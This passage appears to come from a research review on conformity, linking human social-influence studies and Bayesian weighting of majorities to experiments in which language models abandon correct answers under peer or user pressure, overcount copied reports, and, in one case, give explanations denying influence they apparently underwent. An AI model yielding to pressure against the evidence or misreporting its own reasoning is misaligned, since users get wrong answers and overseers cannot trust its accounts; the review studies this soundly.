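Some psychologists think the division between informational and normative influence is a mistake. Spears (2021), in *Social Influence and Group Identity*, sets out John Turner's objection. Turner's self-categorisation theory holds that people see themselves at several levels, including as individuals, as members of particular groups and as human beings. Someone who thinks of himself as a group member expects the other members to see things much as he does. Their judgments therefore inform him, and he may sincerely accept them. Turner called this referent informational influence. It involves both group membership, which Deutsch and Gerard associated with normative influence, and sincere acceptance, which they associated with informational influence. For Asch's subjects, the relevant group may have been everyone with normal eyesight.

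Spears describes an experiment that shows how specific the influence of a group can be. Lea and colleagues put two British and two Dutch people together, a man and a woman of each nationality. Their views moved apart by nationality when they discussed whether British food is bad, and by sex when they discussed whether television should show more sport. A general wish to please everyone present would not produce these splits, though people may have wanted the approval of their own side.

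Turner's objection is a good reason not to treat group membership as only a cue about approval. Deutsch and Gerard had already conceded part of the point in a footnote, while Spears accepts that people do sometimes conform for approval. The same caution applies to models, because a prompt that describes the majority as other AI models implies that they may share the tested model's training, and so perhaps its knowledge and errors. Experimenters can avoid most of this problem by defining groups with an arbitrary label such as a colour. Under Turner's theory, people may trust members of even such a group, but a shared colour is not evidence of competence, so a model that trusted them for that reason would be weighing the evidence wrongly.

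*Rethinking conformity and imitation* (Hodges, 2014) restates a different objection, which Hodges and Geyer made in 2006. The median subject in Asch's experiment contradicted the majority nine times and agreed with it three times. Hodges asks why subjects would disagree so often if they were worried about being liked or doubted their own accuracy. Hodges and Geyer suggest that subjects were trying to respect truth, trust and social solidarity together, dissenting most of the time to make their own view clear and agreeing occasionally to show that they took the others seriously. Hodges doubts that they did this consciously.

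Tact is a plausible explanation for the nine-to-three split, but not the only one. A subject who wanted both to be right and to be liked could also produce it, especially as some of the comparisons were harder than others. Many experiments on models, however, give the model no way to disagree tactfully. In conversation, a model can acknowledge what others think before disagreeing with them, but Bito and colleagues allowed only the name of a fruit in a fixed format, so the model could be polite to the others only by voting with them. In *A Quantitative Approach*, every trial began a new conversation, so a model could not balance dissent on one question with agreement on the next.

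Both objections make it unlikely that each answer has a single cause. Mercier and Morin also call the distinction "not entirely clear-cut", but point out that being accepted by a group and forming accurate beliefs are different functions. Even when two causes contribute to the same answer, an experimenter can vary them separately.

In *Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias*, Toelch, Panizza and Heekeren (2018) did this with 69 people, who judged whether dots on a screen were moving left or right. Arrows showed what two other players had supposedly chosen. Before each trial, participants got a rule to go with the other players, a rule to go against them, or neither. Obeying the rule could affect the other players' pay, but a participant's own pay depended only on being correct. Participants did better when the arrows were right and worse when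 they were wrong, so they were using the arrows as information. The arrows had more effect under the rule to go with the other players and less under the rule to go against them.

Toelch and colleagues used an explicit rule, which is closer to an instruction than to a hope of approval, so they did not quite test normative influence as Deutsch and Gerard meant it. Their method can still be used on language models. The rule changed how much the arrows mattered, so they would have learned less by studying each alone. An experimenter testing a model should likewise use four prompts, one for each combination of strong or weak evidence and the presence or absence of a cue about approval. An experimenter who used only strong evidence could miss a model that yields to the cue only when the evidence is weak.

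## How far a majority's answer counts as evidence

To judge whether a model gives a majority too much weight, we need to know how much weight would be right. For a question with two possible answers, we can use probability theory to calculate this from how confident the model is before it sees the other answers, how accurate the other sources are, and whether they reached their answers independently.

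### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the model's solo answer is correct with probability p. The log-odds in its favour are ln(p/(1 − p)). Another source is right with probability q, so it is q/(1 − q) times as likely to name an option when that option is correct as when it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by this ratio, which amounts to adding ln(q/(1 − q)) to the log-odds. A source that disagrees with the model subtracts the same amount. If k independent sources all disagree, then:

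log-odds of the solo answer = ln(p/(1 − p)) − k × ln(q/(1 − q))

Suppose a model is 95 per cent sure of its solo answer, and seven peers, each 70 per cent accurate, all give the other answer. The log odds of the model's answer start at ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Each peer subtracts ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so seven subtract 5.93. That leaves −2.99, which means the peers are about 95 per cent likely to be right. Four peers would have been enough to make their answer the more likely one. A model that gives up an answer it was 95 per cent sure of may therefore be reasoning well.

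If all seven peers instead copied one source that is 70 per cent accurate, their answers count as a single piece of evidence. The model's log-odds then fall only to 2.10, and the peers have about an 11 per cent chance of being right. The prompt could list the same seven answers in both cases.

A model's stated or internal confidence may be too high, which would distort the sum. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked the model Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They had to divide the model's internal scores by 3.3 before its confidence roughly matched its accuracy. With two options, this also divides the log-odds by 3.3, so an apparent confidence of 95 per cent falls to 71 per cent. A single disagreeing peer who is 70 per cent accurate would almost cancel it.

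The peers' accuracy is just as hard to estimate. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) points out that language models tend to do well together on easy questions and badly together on hard ones, so their average accuracy may be wrong for the question at hand. For example, the seven peers could average 70 per cent by being 90 per cent accurate on half the questions and 50 per cent accurate on the rest. If the model cannot tell which kind of question it is facing, then when all seven disagree with it, they are about 77 per cent likely to be right, down from 95.

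With more than two options, agreement can be stronger evidence, because independent sources who are guessing will seldom choose the same wrong answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, add ln(n − 1) to the weight of an answer when a source choosing among n options spreads its errors evenly over the wrong ones. On a four-option question, this raises the weight of a 70 per cent accurate peer's answer from 0.85 to 1.95. But errors are rarely spread evenly. People who don't know the oldest college in Cambridge are likely to guess a famous one, and if every wrong guess is King's College, the extra weight disappears.

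Under the benchmark, a model should also yield to the majority more readily when it is unsure, so finding this pattern does not by itself show why the model yields.

### Partly shared sources

Real sources usually fall between complete independence and copying. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exact values for agreement in these cases. In their problems, a source forms a view about a hidden yes-or-no fact and issues three reports of that view, each of which may garble it. Each report is right 65 per cent of the time. When the reports err independently, three that agree count as three independent reports. They count as 1.70 when the correlation between their errors is 0.3, as 1.27 when it is 0.6, and as one when they are exact copies.

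The same arithmetic changes the conclusion about the seven peers, who would have about an 18 per cent chance of being right if they all drew on one source in this way, with a correlation of just 0.3. Their agreement makes it almost certain what the source's answer was, but the source in this case is right only 81 per cent of the time, and further reports cannot raise that figure.

Answers from a group of language models may not be independent, because the models often share training data and are sometimes the same model under different names. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) warns that agents built on one base model can produce a spurious majority, and proposes counting each such group as roughly one vote. In simulations for *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a method that treated reports as independent got rapidly worse as the number of reports from one source increased.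 The simulations assumed this dependence, so they show the harm of ignoring it but not how common it is.

Some models ignore whether reports are independent. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged news reports about invented people, which they could not check. Two locally run models accepted far more false claims when the number of reports rose from one to three, and a note explaining that all the reports reprinted one wire story made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro did take the note into account.

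In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) compared 13 models on disputes between sources. Making the evidence behind one side independent shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. When the researchers swapped the two sources' track records, GPT-6 Sol switched sides every time, while GPT-5.4's choices shifted by only 6 points. Both models always correctly identified the source with the better record. A model can evidently understand a fact about its sources and use it in one kind of judgment but not another, so no single test shows that a model follows evidence in general.

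### The sum in Asch's classroom

Students who judged Asch's lines alone made three errors in 444 judgments, so the odds that any one judgment was right were 147 to 1. In the smallest groups, a subject heard five people contradict him before he spoke. If he assumed that everyone's eyesight was equally good and that their errors were independent, one of the five judgments would cancel his own, leaving four. The odds that the majority was right would then be 147 to the fourth power, or more than 400 million to 1, which would make it strange that some subjects held out.

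Odds of 400 million to 1 are a sign that something is wrong with the assumptions. Five people with good eyes would practically never make the same large mistake independently, but they might all give the same wrong answer for a shared reason. They could have misunderstood the instructions, copied the first speaker or been playing a trick. If the subject gives all such reasons together a probability of 1 per cent, he has to weigh that against the two-thirds of 1 per cent chance that his own eyes have failed him, and the majority's chance of being right drops to about 40 per cent.

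The larger the majority's error looks, the weaker its answer is as evidence. When the majority matched a 3-inch line with one of 3¾ inches, a subject could reasonably put the chance that he had misjudged it himself at perhaps one in 10,000, far below the average. The chance of a shared reason stays at 1 per cent, so the majority is now only about 1 per cent likely to be right. When the error is glaring, honest disagreement is an implausible explanation, and only odd ones remain.

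The 1 per cent is a guess, and a trusting subject might have put it much lower. Whether yielding was reasonable could therefore depend on how readily a subject suspected that something other than eyesight explained the group's answers. Mercier and Morin cite a later analysis by Bond in which people who answered privately almost entirely ignored the group on Asch's easy lines but were strongly influenced by it on harder perceptual tasks. This suggests that few people found the group's answers convincing as evidence when the lines were clear, although Bond and Smith's earlier comparison had found no significant difference between public and private answers.

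When seven participants in a prompt all say that 7 × 8 is 54, their agreement is weak evidence that a language model's arithmetic is wrong and good evidence that the prompt is unusual.

### How much weight people give to majorities

Outside Asch's classroom, people more often give a majority too little weight than too much. Mercier and Morin found that people generally follow a majority more when it is larger and when they are less sure of themselves, as they should. But people also tend to give their own opinion more weight than another person's, even when they have no reason to think themselves more competent (egocentric discounting).

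People also underestimate the reliability of majorities in abstract problems. The Condorcet jury theorem states that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. Seven such voters, each right 70 per cent of the time, produce a correct majority 87 per cent of the time. Mercier and two colleagues asked people to estimate such probabilities, and the estimates were consistently too low.

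How well people account for shared sources depends on how they learn about them. In several of the experiments that Mercier and Morin review, participants ignored statistical information, such as a correlation of about 0.8 between several forecasters' errors. Participants did much better when they were told a concrete reason for the agreement. In Conway and Schaller's study, participants played an executive whose colleagues all favoured one purchase, and were more willing to choose the alternative if the colleagues' boss had ordered the agreement. Harkins and Petty found that three students were more persuasive than one if they had thought separately, but not if they had worked as a committee.

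People do not always discount claims that share a source. Readers gave several newspaper articles that all relied on one expert as much weight as articles quoting different experts. Mercier and Morin suggest that the readers may have taken the newspapers' choice of the same expert as a sign of the expert's quality. That would not be foolish, because a person who repeats a claim usually has some reason to trust its source. Even a repeated claim may therefore add a little evidence.

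Mercier and Morin attribute the overall pattern to evolution, since our ancestors could watch one person copy another but never saw dependence expressed as a correlation coefficient. Language models have a different history, but they learned from text that people wrote, so experimenters would do well to describe dependence both in a story about who copied whom and as a number.

### Information cascade tasks

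In most everyday disagreements, q is unknown. Economists got around this with a game. One urn contains two white balls and one black, another contains two black and one white, and the experimenter secretly picks one urn. Each player in turn draws a ball, puts it back and announces which urn they think it came from. Everyone hears the announcements but sees only their own ball.

If the first two players both name the mostly white urn, a third player who draws a black ball should name it too, because two clues outweigh one. Every later player should do the same, whatever they draw. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) defines an *information cascade* as a situation like this, in which a person's best choice no longer depends on their private information. The later announcements reveal nothing about the later draws, so ten matching answers may contain the evidence of only two draws.

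In a cascade task, the decider is told how reliable the information is, so the benchmark can give the exact weight that each clue and each choice deserves. Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber (2016), in *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making*, used the task to measure the weights people give. They presented 40 students in Basel with written scenarios about the urns. Where one urn was more likely, the students chose it 87 per cent of the time. When two or three earlier players contradicted a student's own draw, about three quarters of choices correctly followed the other players.

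In some scenarios the evidence cancels out, for instance when a single earlier player contradicts the student's own draw. Both urns are then equally likely, so any preference shows whose information the student favours. In these ties, the students went with their own draw 80 per cent of the time. Schöbel and colleagues also fitted a model in which the correct weight for every piece of information is 1. The two weights had to add up to 2, and the students gave 0.78 to other people's choices and 1.22 to their own draw.

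In a second study, 40 other students played an assistant physician deciding between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. A symptom replaced the ball, and earlier diagnoses replaced the announcements. Some came from other assistants and some from the medical director, but according to the instructions, everyone was right two times in three. The students gave the director a weight of 1.12, their fellow assistants 0.85 and the symptom 1.03.

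Schöbel and colleagues interpret the extra weight students gave the director as deference to authority, which they treat as a form of normative influence. They admit that the influence was mild, because the students expected no consequences for disagreeing. Some students may also have suspected that a medical director was better at diagnosis than an assistant.

### Nine models in three professions

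*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) applies this design to nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all of which have since had successors. Each model played a clinician, a criminal defence lawyer and an investment analyst. In every trial it received one private clue, such as a symptom, and then the decisions of one to three advisers, whom the prompt labelled as humans or AIs. It had to reason step by step, choose one of two options and state its confidence.

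All the information within a task was equally reliable, at 66.7 per cent in the medical task, 55 per cent in the legal task and 70 per cent in the investment task. Each model completed the 52 trials in each task three times.

The models mostly followed the evidence. They chose the more likely option in 85 to 94 per cent of trials when the evidence only slightly favoured it, and almost always when the evidence was stronger. Their confidence also rose with the evidence. In the medical task, for example, it rose from 66 to 77 to 86 per cent as the correct figure rose from 67 to 80 to 89.

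In the tie trials, the models followed their private clue 54 per cent of the time in the medical task and 61 per cent in the investment task, but only 40 per cent in the legal one. The legal figure is suggestive at best, because the standard deviation was 34 points and neither choice is a mistake when both options are equally likely.

The main evidence is a regression that estimates how far each piece of information moved the log-odds of the models' stated confidence. A weight of 1 means the information moved them by the correct amount. In the legal task, private clues had a weight of 0.81, but human and AI advisers both had weights of about 1.55. In the medical task, private clues had a weight of 0.57 and advisers 0.66. In the investment task, private clues had a weight of 0.85 and advisers 0.71.

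The researchers conclude that models mainly use others' decisions as information, but that high uncertainty adds a "normative-like" pull towards the group. They do not settle where this pull comes from. The models may have picked up human habits from text, or training on human feedback may have taught them that agreeing is a safe way to earn a reward.

### What else could explain the legal result

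The tasks differed in subject as well as uncertainty. The 55 per cent task was always about a criminal trial, the 66.7 per cent task about a patient and the 70 per cent task about a start-up, so any of the differences in wording could have changed the weights. The medical and investment tasks give reason for caution. Their reliabilities are only about three points apart, yet the weight on the private clue rose from 0.57 in the medical task to 0.85 in the investment task, and the order of private and public weights reversed.

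In human studies too, a change of setting evidently can alter how much people rely on their own clue, even when uncertainty stays the same. Schöbel and colleagues kept the clues' reliability at two in three when they moved from urns to the hospital. In matching ties with no director involved, students followed their own clue 80 per cent of the time with urns but only 57 per cent with patients. The two studies used different students, however, and those in the hospital study also saw trials with a director.

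The weights above 1 also look less extreme when converted back into probabilities. At 55 per cent reliability, one piece of information adds only 0.20 in log-odds. A model that hears one adviser and reports 60 per cent confidence instead of the correct 55 has therefore given the adviser twice the correct weight, though its confidence is only five points too high. The estimated weight of 1.55 in the legal task corresponds to a confidence of about 58 per cent. An adviser moved the models by 0.31 in log-odds in that task, less than in the medical task (0.46) or the investment task (0.60). The legal weight is still the highest because the 0.31 is divided by only 0.20.

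That arithmetic cannot fully explain the result, because the private clue was also worth 0.20. If the models had only rounded their confidence upwards, both weights should have risen, but an adviser's decision counted for nearly twice as much as an equally reliable clue.

The overweighting might have reflected approval-seeking, but it might also have reflected the models' prior information about experts. The prompt described the advisers as equally experienced legal experts but gave them an accuracy barely better than chance. A model that did not fully accept that figure, and treated the advisers as somewhat more competent, would overweight them most where their stated accuracy was lowest. It would be misjudging the evidence, or perhaps doubting an implausible instruction, rather than trying to fit in.

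The private clue was not social, but it is a poor control because there was only ever one clue and it came before the advisers' decisions. No condition replaced the advisers with a non-social source of the same reliability, such as a set of test results. We therefore cannot tell whether the models gave extra weight to people or to whatever came last and in larger numbers.

The test of group pressure may also have been weak. The 52 trials and the reported probabilities fit a design in which three advisers never all agreed, so the largest unanimous majority may have been only two advisers.

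Most importantly, no prompt varied whether anyone would see, welcome or resent the model's answer, so even very large weights could not be evidence of normative influence in the functional sense. The researchers acknowledge that the equal weights for humans and AIs do not support the normative reading either.

### Extra weight as a definition

Huixin Zhong, who worked on the language model study, also co-wrote a study of people that uses the same reasoning, *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues, 2026). Zhong and colleagues define normative influence as the extra weight a person gives to one of two equally valid sources, even without overt social pressure. Sixty participants played the role of assistant physician and received diagnoses from human and AI clinicians, all 66.7 per cent accurate. They gave human advice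 a weight of 1.00 and AI advice a weight of 0.87, a gap that Zhong and colleagues attribute mainly to normative influence.

Participants gave human advice exactly the weight it deserved, but gave AI advice too little. They may have doubted the AI's stated accuracy, and Zhong and colleagues concede that participants could have seen human advice as more valid. They also mention that people may regard several AI advisers as a single entity. In that case participants would have been discounting the AIs for lack of independence, which is a judgment about evidence. Participants gave the most excess weight to their own clue, at 1.41, which a wish to please the group would not explain.

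In a second study, 50 people saw each adviser's accuracy on screen, which ranged from 56 to 99 per cent. The gap between humans and AIs disappeared, with a weight of 0.30 for each. Participants followed a majority of three about 75 per cent of the time when it was more accurate than the lone dissenter and about 32 per cent when it was less accurate. A preference for siding with humans should have persisted more strongly when accuracy was displayed more clearly, though Zhong and colleagues suggest that the figures may have drawn attention away from who was giving the advice.

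| Task | Stated reliability | Weight on own clue | Weight on others' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, urns (Schöbel and colleagues) | 66.7% | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| People, hospital (Schöbel and colleagues) | 66.7% | 1.03 | 0.85 equals, 1.12 director |
| People, hospital (Zhong and colleagues) | 66.7% | 1.41 | 1.00 humans, 0.87 AIs |
| People, hospital (Zhong and colleagues) | 56–99% | 0.72 | 0.30 humans, 0.30 AIs |
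| Models, medical (*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*) | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Models, legal (same study) | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 |
| Models, investment (same study) | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The weights from Schöbel and colleagues must average 1, so they show only the balance between sources, whereas the weights from the other studies can all be high or all be low. With that caution, people favoured their own clue over the choices of equals in every study. The models did so only in the investment task, and leaned slightly towards the advisers in the medical task, which was taken almost unchanged from the human experiments. A clue in a prompt may not belong to a model in the way that a ball in the hand belongs to a person.

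### Too much weight without a majority

Models often give extra weight to a proposed answer even when there is no group to agree with, so the extra weight is not in itself a sign of normative influence. Kawada and Kellis gave models arithmetic problems along with a proposed answer, which came either from a tool such as a calculator or from a user. They then measured how much of its initial preference between answers each model kept. Bayes' rule requires a model to keep all of it, since new evidence is added to the old. The nine models tested on this task kept only 20 to 65 per cent.

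If the model that began 95 per cent sure kept 40 per cent of its initial preference, measured in log-odds, it would act as if it were 76 per cent sure, and two of its seven peers would be enough to change its answer. The models kept more of their initial preference when a user proposed the answer than when a tool did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were trying to please the user.

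Kawada and Kellis also asked models to check proposed answers separately. On some logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100 per cent of the answers they had correctly rejected as invalid. If the proposals had come from a unanimous group, this would have looked like Asch's subjects naming a line they knew was wrong.

Kumaran and colleagues tested the effect of a single adviser by telling models that another language model, of stated accuracy, had chosen one of two latitudes. Advice against a model's initial answer had too much effect compared with advice in favour of it. Gemma 3 12B also changed its answer in 33 per cent of trials when its initial answer was hidden, but in only 13 per cent when it was visible. The study of nine models uses a regression that gives each source one fixed weight, which averages over differences like these.

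Newer models may be better at this calculation. Among those that Shao and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the exact answers almost perfectly. At a correlation of 0.3, they gave three agreeing reports the correct weight of 1.70, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them 2.64. When the three reports could only repeat their source, Haiku gave them a weight of 2.91 instead of 1, counting copies almost as if they were independent reports. GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake, and its answers stayed close to the starting probability whatever the reports were.

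Haiku 5.5 would probably also give too much weight to a majority of colleagues, but that would not be evidence that it was trying to fit in. If Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol did the same, poor arithmetic would be a less likely explanation, because both can do the calculation when the reports come from unspecified sources.

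## Why uncertainty does not settle the question

Several teams have found that language models follow a majority more often when they are unsure of their solo answer and, up to a point, when the majority is larger. Some of them infer that the influence is informational, since a model that doesn't know the answer has more to learn from others. The benchmark for weighing evidence does predict this pattern, but a model with a fixed habit of agreeing, which took no account of evidence, would behave in the same way.

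Suppose training has left a model with a pull towards unanimous groups that always subtracts 2 from the log-odds of its solo answer, whoever is in the group. On a two-option question where the model gives its solo answer 95 per cent of the time when alone, the pull raises the rate at which it chooses the group's answer from 5 to 28 per cent. Where it gives its solo answer only 60 per cent of the time, that rate rises from 40 to 83 per cent. The same pull therefore increases conformity by 23 points in the first case and 43 in the second. A model that treated the group's answers as evidence worth 2 in log-odds would produce exactly the same figures.

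### Doubting oneself and doubting the others

Deutsch and Gerard anticipated the problem in their fifth hypothesis, that people who are less certain of their own judgment are more susceptible to both normative and informational influence. Uncertainty increases normative influence because people who are less sure of an answer feel less committed to standing by it, and so are more likely to go along with the group.

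To test the hypothesis, Deutsch and Gerard had subjects judge Asch's lines both with the cards in view and from memory, about three seconds after the cards were removed. The 99 subjects made an average of 2.20 errors in the majority's direction with the lines in view and 2.60 from memory. Those who did the memory series first made more errors over the two series together than those who started with the lines in view (5.71 against 4.12). Deutsch and Gerard suggested that people who had once given in, when it was easy, gave in more readily afterwards. A lack of information does not explain this very well, because these subjects could see the lines throughout the second series.

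Uncertainty may also have strengthened normative influence in particular. Among subjects who had not written down an answer beforehand, those who sat face to face with the majority made 0.23 more errors than those in separate booths when the lines were in view, and 0.93 more when they judged from memory. If uncertainty had increased only informational influence, the gap should have stayed about the same. But each group had only 13 subjects, and the increase in the gap was not statistically significant.

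Deutsch and Gerard's sixth hypothesis is more useful for telling the two influences apart. It predicts that doubts about the others' judgment reduce informational influence, but it makes no such prediction for normative influence. They added it because Asch and the psychologist Leon Festinger had written that people depend more on a group when a situation is less clear. Deutsch and Gerard objected that a task that is hard for one person is usually hard for everyone. Someone who sees the others struggling has no reason to trust any one of them more than himself, although agreement among three unsure judges may still be better evidence than one unsure judgment.

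Suppose a model and its k peers are each right with probability p and err independently. If all k peers contradict the model's solo answer, the log-odds that the solo answer is right are (1 − k) × ln(p/(1 − p)). With six such peers, the peers are about 88 per cent likely to be right when p is 60 per cent, and almost certain to be right when p is 95 per cent. A model that treats its peers as equally reliable should therefore defer more firmly on easy questions, unless it allows for a trick or a shared mistake. Weighing evidence leads to more conformity on hard questions only if the model's confidence in itself falls further than its confidence in its peers, and studies of uncertainty usually measure only its confidence in itself.

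Some experiments have varied how reliable the other sources seemed to the model. Shapira and colleagues gave sources better or worse track records, and Bito and colleagues told models that the other people knew more about the room. Most models responded as the sixth hypothesis predicts, so evidence plays some part in their answers. That does not exclude normative influence. If a model still followed a group that it had strong reason to think incompetent, it could be doing so out of a habit of agreeing or because it did not discount bad evidence enough.

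### Initial confidence in four small models

Zhu and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 with seven to nine billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the factual questions it answered correctly alone, then had one to nine participants give the same wrong answer before the model answered again. The conformity rate, the share of these questions on which the model adopted that wrong answer, generally rose with the number of participants. When the participants' wrong answers differed, Llama 3's accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the dialogue format did not cause the conformity.

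For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the researchers measured a model's initial confidence by the log probability it assigned to its chosen option when it answered alone. For PopQA, which has open-ended questions, they measured how consistent the model's answers were with one another. On MMLU, every model had higher initial confidence on the questions where it never followed the majority, whatever the majority's size, than on those where it followed at least once. These differences were very unlikely to be due to chance. Llama 3 showed a similar pattern on PopQA. It also conformed more in the MMLU subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity.

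The confidence results rule out only a model that follows every majority, no matter how confident the model is in its own answer. All four explanations remain possible in a less extreme form. Even a model playing the part of a subject in an experiment might go along with the majority more readily when it had no clear answer of its own.

Zhu and colleagues learned more by changing how the participants spoke. Compared with neutral phrasing such as "My answer is Kings", hesitant phrasing such as "I guess it's Kings" lowered conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 but raised it in Mistral and Qwen2. A model that weighs evidence properly would conform less to hesitant speakers, so Mistral and Qwen2 changed in the wrong direction. Gemma 2 and Llama 3 changed in the right direction, but tone is an imperfect test of the sixth hypothesis because a hesitant speaker seems less likely to be right and also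 less likely to mind disagreement.

Conformity also fell substantially when an organiser's one-line summary replaced the list of answers. The summary reports the same votes, so a model that weighed them correctly should have responded the same way to both. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 3 attended heavily to the repeated letter in the list, which suggests that the model misweighted the evidence. Approval-seeking is a less natural explanation, because the group is just as unanimous in the summary.

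Another variation added one participant who gave a different wrong answer. Conformity fell markedly in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, although as many participants as before gave the majority's answer. The dissenter may have made the group look less competent, or made disagreement look more acceptable. Like the findings on confidence, this result is consistent with both informational and normative influence.

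### BenchForm and the majority that was right

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, gave models a chance to form an impression of the group first. Their benchmark, BenchForm, contains 3,299 multiple-choice questions that mostly require reasoning, and they tested 11 models on it. Each model answered alone and under four other protocols, in which six agents answered before it:

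- Correct Guidance: the agents all give the right answer.
- Wrong Guidance: the agents all give the same wrong answer.
- Trust: the agents answer several earlier questions correctly, then give a wrong answer to the last one.
- Doubt: the agents answer the earlier questions wrongly, then give the right answer to the last one.

Nobody tells the model which of the earlier answers were correct. For the last three protocols, the conformity rate is the share of questions that a model answered correctly alone but got wrong under the protocol.

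| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |

In the Doubt protocol, agents with a bad record agree on a final answer that is correct, and the conformity rate is the share of correct answers that the model gives up after they agree with it. Llama3-70B's rate fell from 69.9 to 32.6 per cent when the majority shrank from six agents to three. Because the model was moving away from the group, which is the opposite of what most people mean by conformity, this drop is not strong evidence that larger groups exert more influence.

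To reduce the size of the majority, Weng and colleagues reversed the behaviour of the other agents, who then answered the earlier questions correctly and the last one wrongly. Llama3-70B therefore faced a divided group with a mixed record, so the fall cannot be attributed to size alone. The effect of size also varied across models. In Qwen2-72B, the conformity rate rose from about 30 to 39.9 per cent when one of the six agents disagreed with the others.

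A habit of agreeing cannot fully explain Llama3-70B's results under the Doubt protocol, because a model that simply agreed with unanimous groups would have kept its correct answers. Llama3-70B lost more than 60 per cent of them after just one earlier round. A better explanation is that it gave too much weight to the group's earlier wrong answers. A source's bad record is a reason to distrust it, but a poor reason to abandon an answer that one can work out independently. The earlier wrong answers may also have confused the model. Qwen2-7B behaved much more like a model that agrees with everyone. Under Wrong Guidance, it gave wrong answers to 95.3 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly alone, and under Correct Guidance it corrected 98.7 per cent of those it had got wrong alone.

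Comparing Trust with Wrong Guidance comes closer to testing the sixth hypothesis, because the agents unanimously give a wrong final answer in both protocols but have a good record only in Trust. Llama3-70B made three times as many errors when the agents had been right before, and GPT-4o made about 50% more. Qwen2-72B made about the same number, and Gemma2-27B made fewer. We would expect the increases from models that weigh evidence, but Trust also makes the prompt longer and gives the model a history of agreeing with the group. BenchForm has no protocol in which agents with a bad record give another wrong answer, which would have isolated the effect of the record much better.

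Weng and colleagues also asked two models to explain 514 answers that had changed under the protocols. Llama3-70B's explanations acknowledged being influenced in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B's in only 7 of 260. Since the researchers had selected cases where the others' answers had apparently made a difference, Qwen2-72B's denials mainly show that asking a model is a poor way to find out whether it was influenced. The researchers also changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives. Replacing "You are a helpful assistant" with a more independent persona lowered both models' conformity rates. Some of their conformity may therefore have come from the role the prompt implied, though an instruction to think critically could also change how a model weighs evidence.

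### Circles, scans and children's drawings

Hadar Shoval, Gigi and colleagues (2025) report the steepest rise in conformity, in *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment*. They gave GPT-4o three visual tasks, which they ranked from most to least certain: matching a circle, identifying a brain tumour in a medical image, and judging a child's mental state from a drawing of a house. GPT-4o did each task ten times alone, ten times after five peers gave the same wrong answer, and ten times after four peers gave the wrong answer and one gave the right one.

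When it answered alone, the model was correct every time. When its peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, it was correct five times out of ten on circles, four on tumours and never on drawings. When one peer gave the right answer, it was correct eight times on circles, ten on tumours and never on drawings. Hadar Shoval and colleagues conclude that conformity increases systematically with uncertainty, but circles and tumours differ by only one answer when the peers are unanimous, so the trend comes almost entirely from the drawings.

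They also assumed that GPT-4o was uncertain based on the type of task, because psychiatrists often disagree with one another. Its perfect scores when answering alone are no evidence that it was less sure about the drawings, although a model that was right only 80 or 90 per cent of the time could plausibly get ten answers in a row correct.

Hadar Shoval and colleagues changed the peers along with the task, describing them in the prompts as "participants" for the circles, "doctors" for the tumours and "licensed psychiatrists" for the drawings. The correct answers came from expert consensus, so the unanimous view of five psychiatrists should be strong evidence of the correct answer. GPT-4o may have been reasonable to defer to them. The experiment does not rule out any of the four explanations, because expertise, supposed uncertainty and the role implied by the prompt all varied together.

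### Newer models, same inference

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured uncertainty much more carefully. They gave seven models ten-option questions on medicine, economics and business, and asked each question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4). If a model chose the same option every time, they counted it as certain. They then gave it a four-option version, let it answer, introduced another wrong option and asked it to make a final choice between its answer and the new option. The pressure came from a single user, not a majority.

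In economics, the models switched to the new option on an average of 10 per cent of the questions they were certain about and 38 per cent of the others. The rates were 7 and 77 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B, and 5.5 and 21.9 per cent for GPT-5.4. In medical diagnosis, however, GPT-5.4 switched almost as often when it was certain (16.6 per cent) as when it was not (18.1 per cent).

Guo and colleagues interpret switching under certainty as sycophancy, which they compare to normative influence, and the increase in switching under uncertainty as informational influence. Neither interpretation follows, because a single influence of constant strength would produce few switches where a model is nearly certain and many where it is undecided. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* makes the opposite association, treating extra deference in its most uncertain cascade task as "normative-like".

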